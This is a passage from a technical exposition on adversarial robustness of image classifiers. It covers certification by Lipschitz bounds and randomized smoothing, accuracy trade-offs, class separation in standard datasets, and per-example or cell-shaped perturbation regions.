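The linear case also helps explain why the networks of Szegedy and colleagues tolerated much more random noise than deliberate distortion. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each of an input's n numbers has a length of about σ√n, but it typically moves a linear score by only about σ‖w‖. A deliberate change of the same length along w moves the score √n times as far, or 28 times for MNIST and 55 times for CIFAR-10.

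### Matching the label or matching the centre

Adversarial training compares the model's answer at x′ with the label of x. A different approach compares it with the model's own answer at x:

ℓ(f(x), y) + λ · max over x′ in the ball of D(f(x), f(x′))

The first term is the ordinary loss at the centre. In the second term, D measures how much two lists of predicted probabilities differ, and λ sets the weight of that difference. A common choice for D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ pₖ ln(pₖ/qₖ), where p and q are the probabilities at x and x′. Hongyang Zhang and colleagues introduced TRADES, a method of this form, in 2019. Virtual adversarial training, which Miyato and colleagues developed earlier, uses the same kind of agreement term and also applies it to unlabelled pictures.

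The agreement term is a worst-case version of the term Chapelle and colleagues added for unlabelled inputs. D is zero at x′ = x and cannot be negative, so its gradient there is zero, and a gradient search that starts at the centre never moves. TRADES therefore starts from a point slightly away from the centre. Virtual adversarial training uses the second derivatives of D to estimate the direction in which the prediction changes fastest.

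Label-based training and the agreement term can push the model in opposite directions when its prediction is wrong. Suppose the true label is "dog", and the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 at x and 0.6 at x′. The loss for the label "dog" is −ln 0.1 = 2.30 at x and −ln 0.4 = 0.92 at x′, so label-based training would choose a point with a higher loss than x′. The agreement term penalises x′ by 0.23 because the prediction there differs from the wrong prediction at x, so only the ordinary loss at x pushes the model towards "dog".

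For an unlabelled picture, only the agreement term can be used. It pushes the decision boundary away from the picture, which helps if pictures of different classes lie far apart, but it cannot supply the right label. Label-based training and the agreement term both assume that the true label is constant inside the ball. If the true label changes between x and x′, the first trains the model on a wrong label for x′, and the second trains it to ignore a difference that matters to people.

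### Dividing the margin by the Lipschitz constant

A certificate covers the points that a search might miss. According to Brau and colleagues, the kind that takes the least computation needs only one run of the network, provided that the network's Lipschitz constant has a known upper bound.

Let F be the function that turns an input into a list of scores, one per label, and let L be an upper bound on its Lipschitz constant. The margin M is now the highest score minus the second highest. Moving the input a distance r moves the list of scores by at most Lr in L2 distance. The gap between two scores can change by at most √2 times that amount. The worst case lowers one score and raises the other equally, by Lr/√2 each, which closes the gap by √2Lr. The answer therefore cannot change within a distance of

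M / (√2 L)

If L = 1 and the top two scores are 0.8 and 0.3, the certified radius is 0.5/√2, or about 0.35. For a two-class model with a single score whose sign gives the label, the radius is the absolute value of the score divided by L, without the √2.

A large margin does not guarantee a large radius, because multiplying every score by ten multiplies both the margin and L by ten and leaves the radius the same. Brau and colleagues compared two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary network, ResNet-56, had a margin of 10.2, which fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24 around the same image.

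Finding a good value of L is difficult. Computing the exact constant of a network is NP-hard, as *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) notes, so no known method is fast in every case. The product of the layers' constants is often a very loose bound, because the direction one layer stretches most is seldom the direction the next layer stretches most. Szegedy and colleagues' figures for AlexNet give a bound of roughly 790,000. With that bound, even a margin of 10 would certify a radius of only 0.000009.

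Researchers therefore design networks to have a small Lipschitz constant. The main tool is the orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects a vector without changing its length. A training penalty can push each layer's weights towards an orthogonal matrix, but the result is only approximately orthogonal. Computing the weights with a formula that turns any set of numbers into an orthogonal matrix makes them exactly orthogonal. A third option is to start with orthogonal weights and update them only in ways that keep them orthogonal.

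*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses the third option. Each block of the network multiplies its input by orthogonal matrices, shifts some numbers to neighbouring positions in the image, and replaces some with their absolute values. None of these operations can increase the distance between two inputs, so the whole network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Hu and colleagues trained versions with up to two billion parameters. Transformers, the networks behind most current language models, are harder to certify this way because their standard attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

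A network with a small Lipschitz constant L can still have margins too small to give useful certificates, so training must also enlarge them. One suitable loss is max(0, √2Lε − M), where M here is the correct label's score minus the highest other score. This loss is zero exactly when the network classifies the example correctly with a certified radius of at least ε. GloRo, another method that Brau and colleagues describe, adds an extra label meaning "not certified", whose score is the runner-up's score plus √2Lε. The network's answer is certified at radius ε when the extra label does not have the highest score, so ordinary classification training also trains for certification.

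The proof holds for exact arithmetic, but the guarantee can fail in software. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and colleagues found flaws in the reference code for GloRo. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, but attacks found more adversarial examples within that distance than that rate allows. A common source of error is the power method, which approaches a layer's constant from below. Stopping it early underestimates L, and dividing by this smaller L makes the radius too large.

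### Voting under noise

Randomized smoothing gets a known Lipschitz constant without restricting the network. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any base classifier f and define a new classifier g. For an input x, g returns the label that f is most likely to give when Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ disturbs every number in x. If f returns the winning label with probability pA and the runner-up with probability pB, then g gives the same answer at every point closer to x than

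R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. If σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, then Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) = −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

The proof for two labels finds the lowest probability the winning label could have after a move δ, given only that pA = 0.9 at x. The base classifier that gives this minimum is linear, and its boundary is perpendicular to δ, at a distance of 1.28σ from x in the direction of the move. With this classifier, the probability of the winning label after the move is Φ(1.28 − ‖δ‖/σ), which falls to one half when ‖δ‖ = 1.28σ, again 0.64.

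Since the worst case is an actual classifier, no larger radius follows from pA and pB alone. Cohen and colleagues also prove that the region they can certify from these probabilities is exactly an L2 ball. The region is a ball because the noise has the same spread in every direction, not because of how people judge similarity.

Smoothing also divides a margin by a Lipschitz constant. A label's score G is Φ⁻¹ of the probability that the base classifier f gives that label under noise. G has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ, however steep f is. The margin is the difference between two labels' scores, so its Lipschitz constant is at most 2/σ, and dividing the margin by 2/σ gives the radius R.

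The probabilities have to be estimated by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies of each image to guess the winning label and 100,000 more to find a lower bound on pA, with a 0.1% chance of error. They set pB to 1 minus that bound. Certifying one image took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes. The number of samples limits the radius that can be certified, to about 1.5σ if all of 100 samples agree and about 3.8σ if all of 100,000 agree. These limits apply even to a base classifier that gives the same answer to every input.

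A standard ImageNet input has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, so noise with σ = 0.5 typically moves it a distance of about 194, roughly 300 times the certified radius of 0.64 in the example above. The base classifier needs to recognise these noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues train it on noisy copies that keep the original labels. This is vicinal training with a Gaussian density, and it assumes that noise of this size usually does not change the true label. They point out that larger images stay recognisable under more noise, which allows a larger σ and hence larger certified radii.

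### Current scores

Empirical scores are upper bounds on a model's robust accuracy, and certified scores are lower bounds. RobustBench tests models with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, but also accepts results from attacks tailored to a particular model and reports the lowest known accuracy. Scionis and colleagues built a different set of attacks that matched or beat AutoAttack in the L2 ball on 12 of 13 models, averaged over all radii, so other attacks can find errors that AutoAttack misses.

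In 2023, Wang and colleagues reported an empirical score of about 85% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5, after training on large numbers of computer-generated images. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) lists smoothing and Lipschitz networks as the leading approaches to certification in the L2 ball. Hu and colleagues' largest CIFAR-10 network has a certified score of 55.8% at a radius of 108/255, or about 0.42. A certified score cannot rise as the radius grows, so the network's score at 0.5 is at most 55.8%.

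The table shows their 2026 results beside the first results of Cohen and colleagues, from 2019. Ordinary accuracy is accuracy on unaltered test images.

| Dataset | Source | Method | Radius | Certified score | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Hu and colleagues | Lipschitz | 0.14 | 81.7% | 92.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Hu and colleagues | Lipschitz | 0.28 | 68.6% | 92.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Hu and colleagues | Lipschitz | 0.42 | 55.8% | 92.7% |
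| ImageNet | Hu and colleagues | Lipschitz | 0.14 | 41.2% | 57.0% |
| ImageNet | Hu and colleagues | Lipschitz | 1.0 | 22.4% | 41.0% |
| ImageNet | Cohen and colleagues | Smoothing | 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| ImageNet | Cohen and colleagues | Smoothing | 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| ImageNet | Cohen and colleagues | Smoothing | 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

At a radius of 1.0 on ImageNet, smoothing already scored higher in 2019 than the Lipschitz network of 2026. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues raised smoothing's certified score at a radius of 0.5 to 71% by removing the noise with an image-generating model before classification. However, a smoothing certificate has a small chance of being false, whereas a Lipschitz certificate is deterministic. Smoothing also needs thousands of runs per image, compared with one for a Lipschitz certificate, so its scores usually come from a small sample of the test set (500 ImageNet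 images for Cohen and colleagues).

A change of L2 size 1.0, spread evenly over an ImageNet picture, shifts each pixel value by only about 0.7 brightness steps. Scionis and colleagues use a reference radius of 3.0 for ImageNet, or about 2.0 steps, which is close to the 2.3 steps of the standard CIFAR-10 radius of 0.5. When they used a different radius on CIFAR-10, 17 of 20 models moved at least five places in the rankings.

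### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Robust models usually classify unaltered images less accurately. Mądry and colleagues' wide CIFAR-10 network had an accuracy of 95.2% after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training in the L∞ ball. Certified models also become less accurate on unaltered images as the target radius grows. Cohen and colleagues' smoothed ImageNet classifiers had ordinary accuracies of 67%, 57% and 44% with σ at 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. Hu and colleagues' ImageNet networks had an ordinary accuracy of 57.0% when trained for a radius of 0.14 and 41.0% when trained for a radius of 1.0.

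Tsipras and colleagues argued that this conflict can be unavoidable, using an artificial problem in which the label is +1 or −1. One strong feature of the input equals the label in, say, 95% of cases. Many weak features each equal a small multiple of the label plus noise. With 10,000 weak features, a multiple of 0.03 and noise of standard deviation 1, predicting the label from the sign of their average is right 99.9% of the time. But an L∞ change of 0.06 can flip the sign of every weak feature's mean, and the same rule is then wrong 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature resists this change but is right only 95% of the time.

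The example depends on the choice of distance. Reversing all 10,000 weak features takes a change of L2 length 0.06 × √10,000 = 6, while reversing the strong feature takes only 2. At an L2 radius of 0.5, the average of the weak features still gives the right label about 99.4% of the time, so the classifier that uses this average is better on both measures and the conflict disappears. Other problems could produce a conflict in the L2 ball, but only if the classes are close enough together for the balls to matter.

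Part of the loss of accuracy in practice comes from limits of the models and their training. Rosca and colleagues' small network lost much of its accuracy when every layer was limited to a Lipschitz constant of 1. However, Brau and colleagues cite a proof that residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to its input, can approximate any single-output function with a Lipschitz constant of 1 even under that constraint. Results have also improved over time. Hu and colleagues' largest Lipschitz network, trained partly on generated images, reached an ordinary accuracy of 92.7% on CIFAR-10, compared with 71.6% to 81.6% for the earlier Lipschitz networks in their comparison that used no additional data.

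Among models trained on the same data, there is still a trade-off between certified score and ordinary accuracy. AOL, an earlier Lipschitz network, has a certified score of 49.0% at a radius of 0.42 and an ordinary accuracy of 71.6%. Hu and colleagues' network with 64 million parameters has a lower certified score, 45.9%, but a higher ordinary accuracy, 81.5%.

### The cost in data

Schmidt and colleagues proved in 2018 that robust learning can need far more examples than ordinary learning. In their model, each class is a Gaussian cloud of points. For suitable clouds, a single labelled example is enough to learn a classifier with low ordinary error, but learning one that also resists L∞ changes requires a number of examples that grows roughly as the square root of the number of dimensions. The result applies to every learning method, but only for this family of problems and the L∞ distance.

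Experiments on CIFAR-10 also show that certified accuracy depends strongly on training data. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement by Prach and Lampert in which doubling the training set added about 5% to certified robust accuracy. In Hu and colleagues' results for models with 256 million parameters, adding generated images raised certified accuracy by 6.0 points at a radius of 0.14 (from 73.2% to 79.2%) and by 11.6 points at 0.42 (from 43.3% to 54.9%).

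Generated images partly relieve the shortage, and unlabelled photographs can help through the agreement term, but the returns diminish. Brau and colleagues describe a CIFAR-10 network that reached 74% robust accuracy after training on 300 million generated images, which took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. They do not name the distance, so the 74% is not comparable with the L2 scores above. The scaling law for that network predicts a plateau near 90%, and reaching it would take about 10³⁰ operations.

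### The cost in parameters

A network needs more capacity to separate balls than to separate points, because the boundary has to go around every ball. Mądry and colleagues found that very small networks trained against a strong search gave every input the same label, although the same networks were accurate after ordinary training. Larger networks reached a lower worst-case loss.

Bubeck and Sellke gave a general argument in 2021. Suppose a network with p parameters fits N training examples in d dimensions, and fits them more closely than the noise in their labels should allow. Under fairly broad conditions on the data, its Lipschitz constant must then be at least of the order of

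√(Nd/p)

When p is close to N, which is roughly enough to memorise the labels, the bound is √d, or about 55 for CIFAR-10. The bound falls to about 1 only when p is close to Nd, which is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million.

These numbers are rough because the formula omits constants. If photographs vary in far fewer than 3,072 independent ways, a smaller number may replace d. The argument does not apply to a network that does not fit the noise in its labels. The bound gives only the minimum number of parameters a smooth fit needs, so having that many does not guarantee a smooth fit.

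Hu and colleagues found that larger networks usually had higher certified scores, except on CIFAR-10 without generated images. On 400 ImageNet classes at a radius of 1.0, making the network four times as wide raised the certified score from 22.9% to 30.0%. Making it deeper helped up to 64 layers, after which the score levelled off at about 27%. On CIFAR-10 without generated images, going from 64 million to 256 million parameters raised ordinary accuracy from 81.5% to 85.0% but lowered the certified score at a radius of 0.42 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting on a small dataset. With generated images, going from 256 million to 512 million parameters raised the certified score at the same radius from 54.9% to 55.8%.

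### A constant answer and the right answer

Neither certificate uses the true label. Brau and colleagues point out that if a model is confidently wrong at x, a certificate guarantees that it stays wrong throughout the certified region. Certifying correctness would require the true label when the model is in use, and they know of no method that comes close to certifying it.

Certified accuracy partly addresses this problem by counting only test examples that the model classifies correctly, but this checks correctness only at the centre of the ball.

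If the true label changes inside the certified ball, the certificate implies that the model makes an error there. Suppose that x′ lies in the certified ball around x but has a different true label. The certificate guarantees that the model gives both inputs the same answer, so if it is right about x, as certified accuracy requires, it must be wrong about x′. Researchers have found such inputs for a certified model by asking people to label them. The benchmark still counts x as a success, and a method that enlarges the certified ball can score higher by extending the model's answer to more inputs that people would label differently.

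## How large the ball can be

Every method that trains or certifies a constant answer within a ball needs a radius ε, and the labelled examples limit how large it can be. If two examples with different labels are a distance d apart, the point halfway between them lies in both balls whenever ε is at least d/2. The model gives that point only one answer, and the point has at most one true label, so neither the model's answer nor the true label can match the example's label throughout both balls. A shared radius therefore avoids conflict only if every pair of examples with different labels is more than 2ε apart.

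Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, turn this constraint into a minimum error rate. Given k examples from each of two classes, they link every pair with different labels whose distance is at most 2ε. A classifier can be right throughout the ball of at most one example in each linked pair. If m linked pairs share no examples, the classifier must therefore make an error somewhere in the balls of at least m of the 2k examples. With 2,000 images per class and 400 such pairs, for instance, no classifier can have a robust accuracy above 90%. Bhagoji and colleagues also prove that when m is as large as possible, some classifier fails on only m examples.

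The bound was computed for pairs of classes under L2 distance and compared with adversarially trained networks. Training stopped converging above a radius of 3.8 on MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10. However, the radius at which overlapping balls reduce the best possible classifier to guessing is much larger on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, so overlap did not stop the training on CIFAR-10.

### Distances between classes in standard datasets

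In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured how far apart the classes are in four image datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (digits from photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (a nine-class subset of ImageNet). For every image, they measured the distance to the closest training image with a different label, using L∞ rather than L2.

| Dataset | Radius in use (ε) | Separation needed (2ε) | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training |
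|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

All the distances exceed 2ε, though the smallest on SVHN is only about 1.5 times that. The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet exclude a few duplicate or very noisy images.

The L2 distance between two images is at least as large as their L∞ distance, so the CIFAR-10 figure guarantees an L2 distance of only 0.212 between training images with different labels. Balls of the standard L2 radius, 0.5, need a distance of 1.0 to avoid overlapping. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) extends the bound of Bhagoji and colleagues to more than two classes. It reports that the lowest achievable error on the full training sets of MNIST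 and CIFAR-10 is zero at an L2 radius of 2.0. Training images with different labels that are less than 4.0 apart must therefore be absent or very rare, and the CIFAR-10 training set allows a radius four times the standard one. *Black-Box Certification with Randomized Smoothing* (2020) reports certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at somewhat larger radii, up to 2.25.

### What the separation proves

Yang and colleagues prove that if every two classes are at least 2r apart, there is an accurate classifier that is robust to any change smaller than r. It returns the class closest to the input, measuring the distance to a class as the distance to the nearest possible input of that class. An input of class y is at distance zero from y and at least 2r from every other class. After moving by less than r, it is still less than r from y and more than r from every other class, so the classifier still returns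 y.

They conclude that robust networks lose accuracy because of current training methods, not because of the data. To show that ordinary network designs can represent such a classifier, they trained networks on the test images as well, and these reached a robust accuracy of 99.98% on MNIST and 99.99% on CIFAR-10 under a gradient attack. When they used standard robust training without the test images, their best CIFAR-10 network reached 48.6% on test images and about 91% on training images. Adding dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, raised the test figure to 52.3%. *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2021) constructs a two-layer network that is perfectly robust on any separated dataset. Its size grows in proportion to the number of examples, and it can work by comparing an input with all of them.

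The theorem applies to all possible inputs, but the measurements cover only tens or hundreds of thousands of images per dataset. Adding images can reduce the smallest distance between classes but cannot increase it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this limit but argue that close pairs from different classes must be rare, since they found none between the test and training images.

In another experiment, they gave the images random labels and measured the distances again. The smallest distance between training images with different labels fell to 0.231 on MNIST and 0.125 on CIFAR-10, which is still more than 2ε. By the same argument, a classifier that is accurate and robust on these images exists even when the labels are random. At these radii, the balls stay apart on both datasets mainly because the images are sparse. Separation is therefore good evidence that a model can give a constant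 answer in every ball, but very weak evidence that the true label is constant there.

A ball around a training image can contain images from outside the dataset that have a different true label. In *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019) show a CIFAR-10 training image of a bird whose L∞ ball of radius 8 brightness steps contains images that look like deer. Yang and colleagues found that the smallest distance between training images of different classes is about 54 steps, so balls around them meet only at a radius of 27. Balaji and colleagues' statement that balls of radius 8 around different classes overlap therefore can't be true of the training images. The deer images in the bird's ball are not in the training set, and a model that learns to answer "bird" throughout the ball will be wrong about such images when they turn up later.

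The two explanations are hard to separate using accuracy figures. *SORA* (2026), a paper on a fast method of adversarial training, reports that as the shared radius on CIFAR-10 rose from 4 to 16 steps, accuracy on unaltered images fell from 87.9% to 67.7% and accuracy under attack fell from 66.9% to 27.1%. Even the largest radius is well below 27 steps, so conflicts between training images did not cause the drop. Poor generalisation could explain it, as Yang and colleagues argue, and so could labels that change at unseen points, as with the bird and the deer.

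### One shared radius

To see the drawback of using a single radius for every training example, suppose each input is one number and there are three examples: class A at 0, class B at 1 and class A at 10.

| Example | Distance to nearest example of the other class | Half that distance | Resulting ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| A at 0 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| B at 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| A at 10 | 9 | 4.5 | 5.5 to 14.5 |

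If the examples at 0 and 10 on a line are labeled A and the example at 1 is labeled B, a shared radius cannot exceed 0.5 without the balls around 0 and 1 overlapping. The example at 10 could have a radius of 4.5, but giving every example that radius would put the B example inside the ball around 0. At any shared radius above 0.5, no model can be right throughout both overlapping balls, so a model that answers "A" to every input does as well as possible by being right throughout two of the three. An evaluation that uses too large a radius can therefore favor a model that ignores a class.

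Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, prove that in some problems with well-separated classes, a radius slightly above the limit makes the most robust classifier disagree with the most accurate one on half of all inputs. For example, two equally common inputs with different labels might lie at 0 and 1. With a radius of 0.5, a boundary halfway between them classifies both balls correctly, provided the balls exclude their edges. With a radius of 0.51, that boundary cuts both balls and so fails on both, while a classifier that always gives the same label fails on only one.

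A shared radius small enough for the closest pair of points from different classes can be too small for other points. Chowdhury and Urner place four points in a plane: (−1, 0.9) and (1, 0.9) in one class, and (−1, 1.1) and (1, 2) in the other. The two points on the left limit the shared radius to 0.1. A horizontal boundary at height 1 stays at least 0.1 from every point, but it is only 0.1 from (1, 0.9), which is 1.1 away from the nearest point of the other class.

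Engineers who use a single radius can accept a few conflicts. Chowdhury and Urner prove that if 1% of inputs lie within a distance r of the most accurate classifier's boundary, the classifier with the best robust accuracy at radius r loses at most one percentage point of ordinary accuracy. Nobody knows that boundary for photographs, so the theorem can't be used to calculate the loss for CIFAR-10. Setting the radius exactly at the limit also makes learning harder. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) gives an example where many linear classifiers are accurate but only one is robust at the full radius.

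### Half the distance to another class

The table's third column follows the general rule that each example's radius is half the distance to the nearest example of another class. Under this rule, balls of different classes never overlap. If two examples x and z have different labels and are a distance d apart, the nearest example of another class is at most d away from each, so neither radius exceeds d/2. A point inside both balls would be less than d/2 from each example, so the route from x to z through that point would be shorter than d, which is impossible. The balls can still touch at the halfway point, as those around 0 and 1 do at 0.5. Chowdhury and Urner avoid this shared point by leaving the surface out of each ball.

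Chowdhury and Urner use the rule to generate training data by drawing random points from each ball and giving them the label of its centre. If every input has a definite label, a nearest-neighbour classifier trained on these points still approaches perfect ordinary accuracy as the number of original examples grows. No such guarantee exists for neural networks, though they conjecture that other learners that approach the best ordinary accuracy would still do so when trained on the generated points.

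The rule depends on every label being right. If someone adds an example at 9.9 and labels it B by mistake, the radius of the example at 10 drops from 4.5 to 0.05. Even with correct labels, a ball that excludes every known example of another class can still contain an unknown one, like the deer near the bird.

### Radii that training adjusts

Chapelle and colleagues varied the size of the vicinity from example to example in their work on vicinal risk. They set each Gaussian's width to the average distance from the example to its five closest neighbors in the training set, multiplied by a factor common to all examples, so the vicinity is wider where data are sparse. On the breast cancer data with 10 training cases, this reduced the error from 10.8% with one fixed width to 9.6%. With 80 cases, the error fell from 3.9% to 3.7%.

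These widths do not depend on the labels, so they do not prevent conflicts. On the line, the average distance to the other two examples is 5.5 for the example at 0 and 9.5 for the example at 10. The example at 10 would therefore get less than twice the width of the example at 0, whereas the half-distance rule gives it nine times the radius.

Balaji and colleagues adapt the radius during adversarial training, using L∞ balls. After a warm-up with a shared radius, their method tries a slightly larger radius for each image than in the previous pass through the data. If the attack fails to change the model's answer, the method keeps the larger radius. If the attack succeeds, the method tries the old radius and shrinks it if the attack succeeds there too. Images that the model misclassifies without any attack are used in training unaltered.

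On CIFAR-10, replacing a shared radius of 8 steps with adaptive radii raised the larger network's accuracy on unaltered images from 86.9% to 91.3%. Its accuracy under a direct attack of 8 steps rose slightly, from 44.8% to 46.5%, but its accuracy under attacks computed on a separately trained copy fell from 62.8% to 58.2%. On ImageNet, compared with a network trained at 16 steps, a ResNet-50 trained with adaptive radii was more accurate on unaltered images (62.7% against 51.0%) and under attacks of 4 steps (61.5% against 50.9%), but much less accurate under attacks of 16 steps (22.7% against 35.8%).

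The radius this method finds depends on the model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the distance to the nearest change in a model's answer the local robust radius. Balaji and colleagues would ideally stop growing each ball when it reaches an image of another class, but their algorithm can only check whether the attack changes the model's answer. If the training image shows a bird and the model wrongly answers "bird" for nearby images of deer, the attack fails and the ball grows past them. They report that images with small radii often look ambiguous, and that images with large radii remain recognisable after changes of 16 steps. This suggests that the radius found using the model is related to the distance at which the true class changes, but they judged the images by eye.

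Max-margin adversarial training, which Ding and colleagues developed, pushes the boundary away from each example directly. *Adaptive Adversarial Training Does Not Increase Recourse Costs* (2023) gives its objective as

Σ max(0, d_max − d(xᵢ)) + β Σ ℓ(f(xⱼ), yⱼ)

The first sum runs over correctly classified examples, and d(xᵢ) is the distance from xᵢ to the model's boundary. The second sum is the ordinary loss on misclassified examples, weighted by β. An example stops contributing to the first sum once its distance reaches d_max, a threshold that all examples still share. If the boundary lies at t, between the examples at 0 and 1, then with d_max = 0.5 the first sum is |t − 0.5|, which is smallest when the boundary is halfway. With d_max = 1, the sum equals 1 wherever the boundary lies between them, so minimizing it no longer places the boundary in the middle.

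*Taming the Long Tail* (2026) presents a recent adaptive method, which adjusts the size of the changes for datasets where some classes have far fewer examples than others. Its analysis, too, takes for granted that a change to the input leaves the true label the same.

### Cells in place of balls

*Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2019) replaces the ball with the Voronoi cell, the set of inputs at least as close to one training example as to any other. In the example on the line, the three cells are the inputs up to 0.5, those from 0.5 to 5.5, and those from 5.5 upwards. Cells meet only at their borders, and there is no radius to choose.

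The attack used in training searches the whole cell for the input with the highest loss. With L2 distance each cell is convex, so a search that leaves the cell could return to the nearest point inside it, but Khoury and Hadfield-Menell use a method that takes less computation and also works for other distances. They stop the search when the next step would leave the cell, and check only the ten nearest examples from each of the other classes. They ignore examples of the same class, since crossing into their cells doesn't change the label.

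Khoury and Hadfield-Menell tested their method, which trains on cells instead of balls, on MNIST with L∞ changes. At 0.4 per pixel, their network was 76.3% accurate, against 2.6% for the network of Mądry and colleagues, which had trained at 0.3. A radius of 0.4 is more than half the smallest distance between classes in Yang and colleagues' table, so some balls of that size around examples of different classes overlap. Averaged over all the radii tested, the cell-trained network was 81% accurate and Mądry and colleagues' network 67%, while ball-based training at 0.4 reached 76%. On CIFAR-10 both approaches averaged 29%, and the cell-trained network was less accurate on unaltered images. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell used only two fairly simple gradient attacks, so stronger ones might reduce the advantage on MNIST.

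Assuming that the label is constant across a cell is a stronger assumption than assuming it is constant across a ball. The cell of the B example reaches to 5.5, which is 4.5 away from its only example. In pixel space, a cell can include pictures that people would not recognise as anything. *Measuring Adversarial Robustness using a Voronoi-Epsilon Adversary* (2020) keeps only the part of each ball that lies in the example's cell. With a radius ε of 3, the example at 0 gets the region from −3 to 0.5, and the one at 1 gets the region from 0.5 to 4. When ε is below half the smallest distance between any two examples, the regions are whole balls.

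In *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021) ask how large the regions can be without any loss of accuracy. They start from the most accurate possible classifier, which returns the more probable of two labels for each input that can occur. They give every other input the label of the nearest input that can occur. The region around x then contains every point closer to x than to any input of the other class. The largest ball centered at x that fits inside this region has a radius of half the distance from x to the other class, as in the half-distance rule.

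Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri prove that their classifier is constant on all these regions and still has the best possible accuracy. They also prove that no equally accurate classifier can have larger regions around every input, though it may have larger ones around some. If 0, 1 and 10 are the only inputs that occur, the regions meet at 0.5 and 5.5, so one region can grow only if a neighbouring region with a different label shrinks. Nearest-neighbour voting approaches this ideal as the number n of examples grows, provided the number of voters grows faster than log n but slower than n. These results guarantee accuracy only on inputs that occur. Elsewhere, the classifier uses the label of the nearest input that occurs, and people might well disagree with that label.

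### Inputs without a clear label

Some inputs have no single true label, because people disagree about them. If both labels are equally probable at x, Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri give x a region that contains only x itself, and the regions of nearby inputs are small too. For example, suppose inputs range from 0 to 1, and input x has the label "+" with probability x. The region of 0.6 extends down only to 0.55, and the region of 0.51 only to 0.505. Any fixed positive radius is therefore too large for some inputs near 0.5.

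Some standard datasets contain identical images with different labels. Yang and colleagues found an SVHN image that appears twice in the training set, once labeled "1" and once labeled "5". In Restricted ImageNet, three images appear under both the cat and dog labels. The distance between the two copies is zero, so the half-distance rule gives them a radius of zero. Yang and colleagues removed these images before reporting the separation.

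A soft label, which gives a probability for each class, can represent such disagreement. Suppose 60% of people read a digit as a 4 and 40% read it as a 9. With the single label "4", the cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the model's probability for "4" approaches 1. With the soft label, the loss is lowest when the model gives "4" a probability of 0.6. However, using the soft label throughout a ball assumes that people would split 60 to 40 everywhere in it. Near an ambiguous digit, a small change to one stroke could easily shift the split. Limiting how fast the predicted probability can change therefore fits this situation better than requiring it to stay constant.

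According to *A Survey of Secure Semantic Communications* (2025), customized adversarial training chooses a radius for each example and gives it a soft label, with the amount of smoothing tied to that radius. The soft label allows for doubt about points far from the example. An ambiguous picture needs a different method, because its label is already in doubt at the centre of the ball.

Overlapping balls can also make soft answers optimal, even if every example has a clear label. Dai and colleagues consider three examples from three classes whose balls overlap in pairs but share no common point. A classifier that must pick one label can be right throughout only one of the three balls. If it can instead split its answer evenly between the two labels wherever two balls overlap, it gives every example's label a probability of at least 1/2 throughout its ball. Its expected error is then 1/2, compared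 with 2/3 when it must pick one label. With only two classes, soft answers have no such advantage. Dai and colleagues expect little difference at the radii in common use, where few balls overlap. At those radii, the main reason to use soft labels is that people disagree about some of the pictures.

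## How little of the input space the balls cover

Training images are sparse, which keeps the balls of different classes apart but also leaves most of the space between images outside every ball. Training on the balls therefore directly constrains the model in only a small part of the region where new images can appear.

### Volume in many dimensions

Multiplying the radius of a d-dimensional ball by s multiplies its volume by s^d. Shrinking the radius by 10% leaves a disc with 81% of its area and a three-dimensional ball with 73% of its volume. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, it leaves a ball with 0.9^3072, or about 10⁻¹⁴¹, of its volume. Half the volume of a ball in this many dimensions lies in the outermost 0.023% of its radius, so a random point in the ball is almost certain to be very near the surface.

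The possible CIFAR-10 pictures fill a cube with sides of length 1. The volume of a ball of radius ε is

π^(d/2) ε^d / Γ(d/2 + 1)

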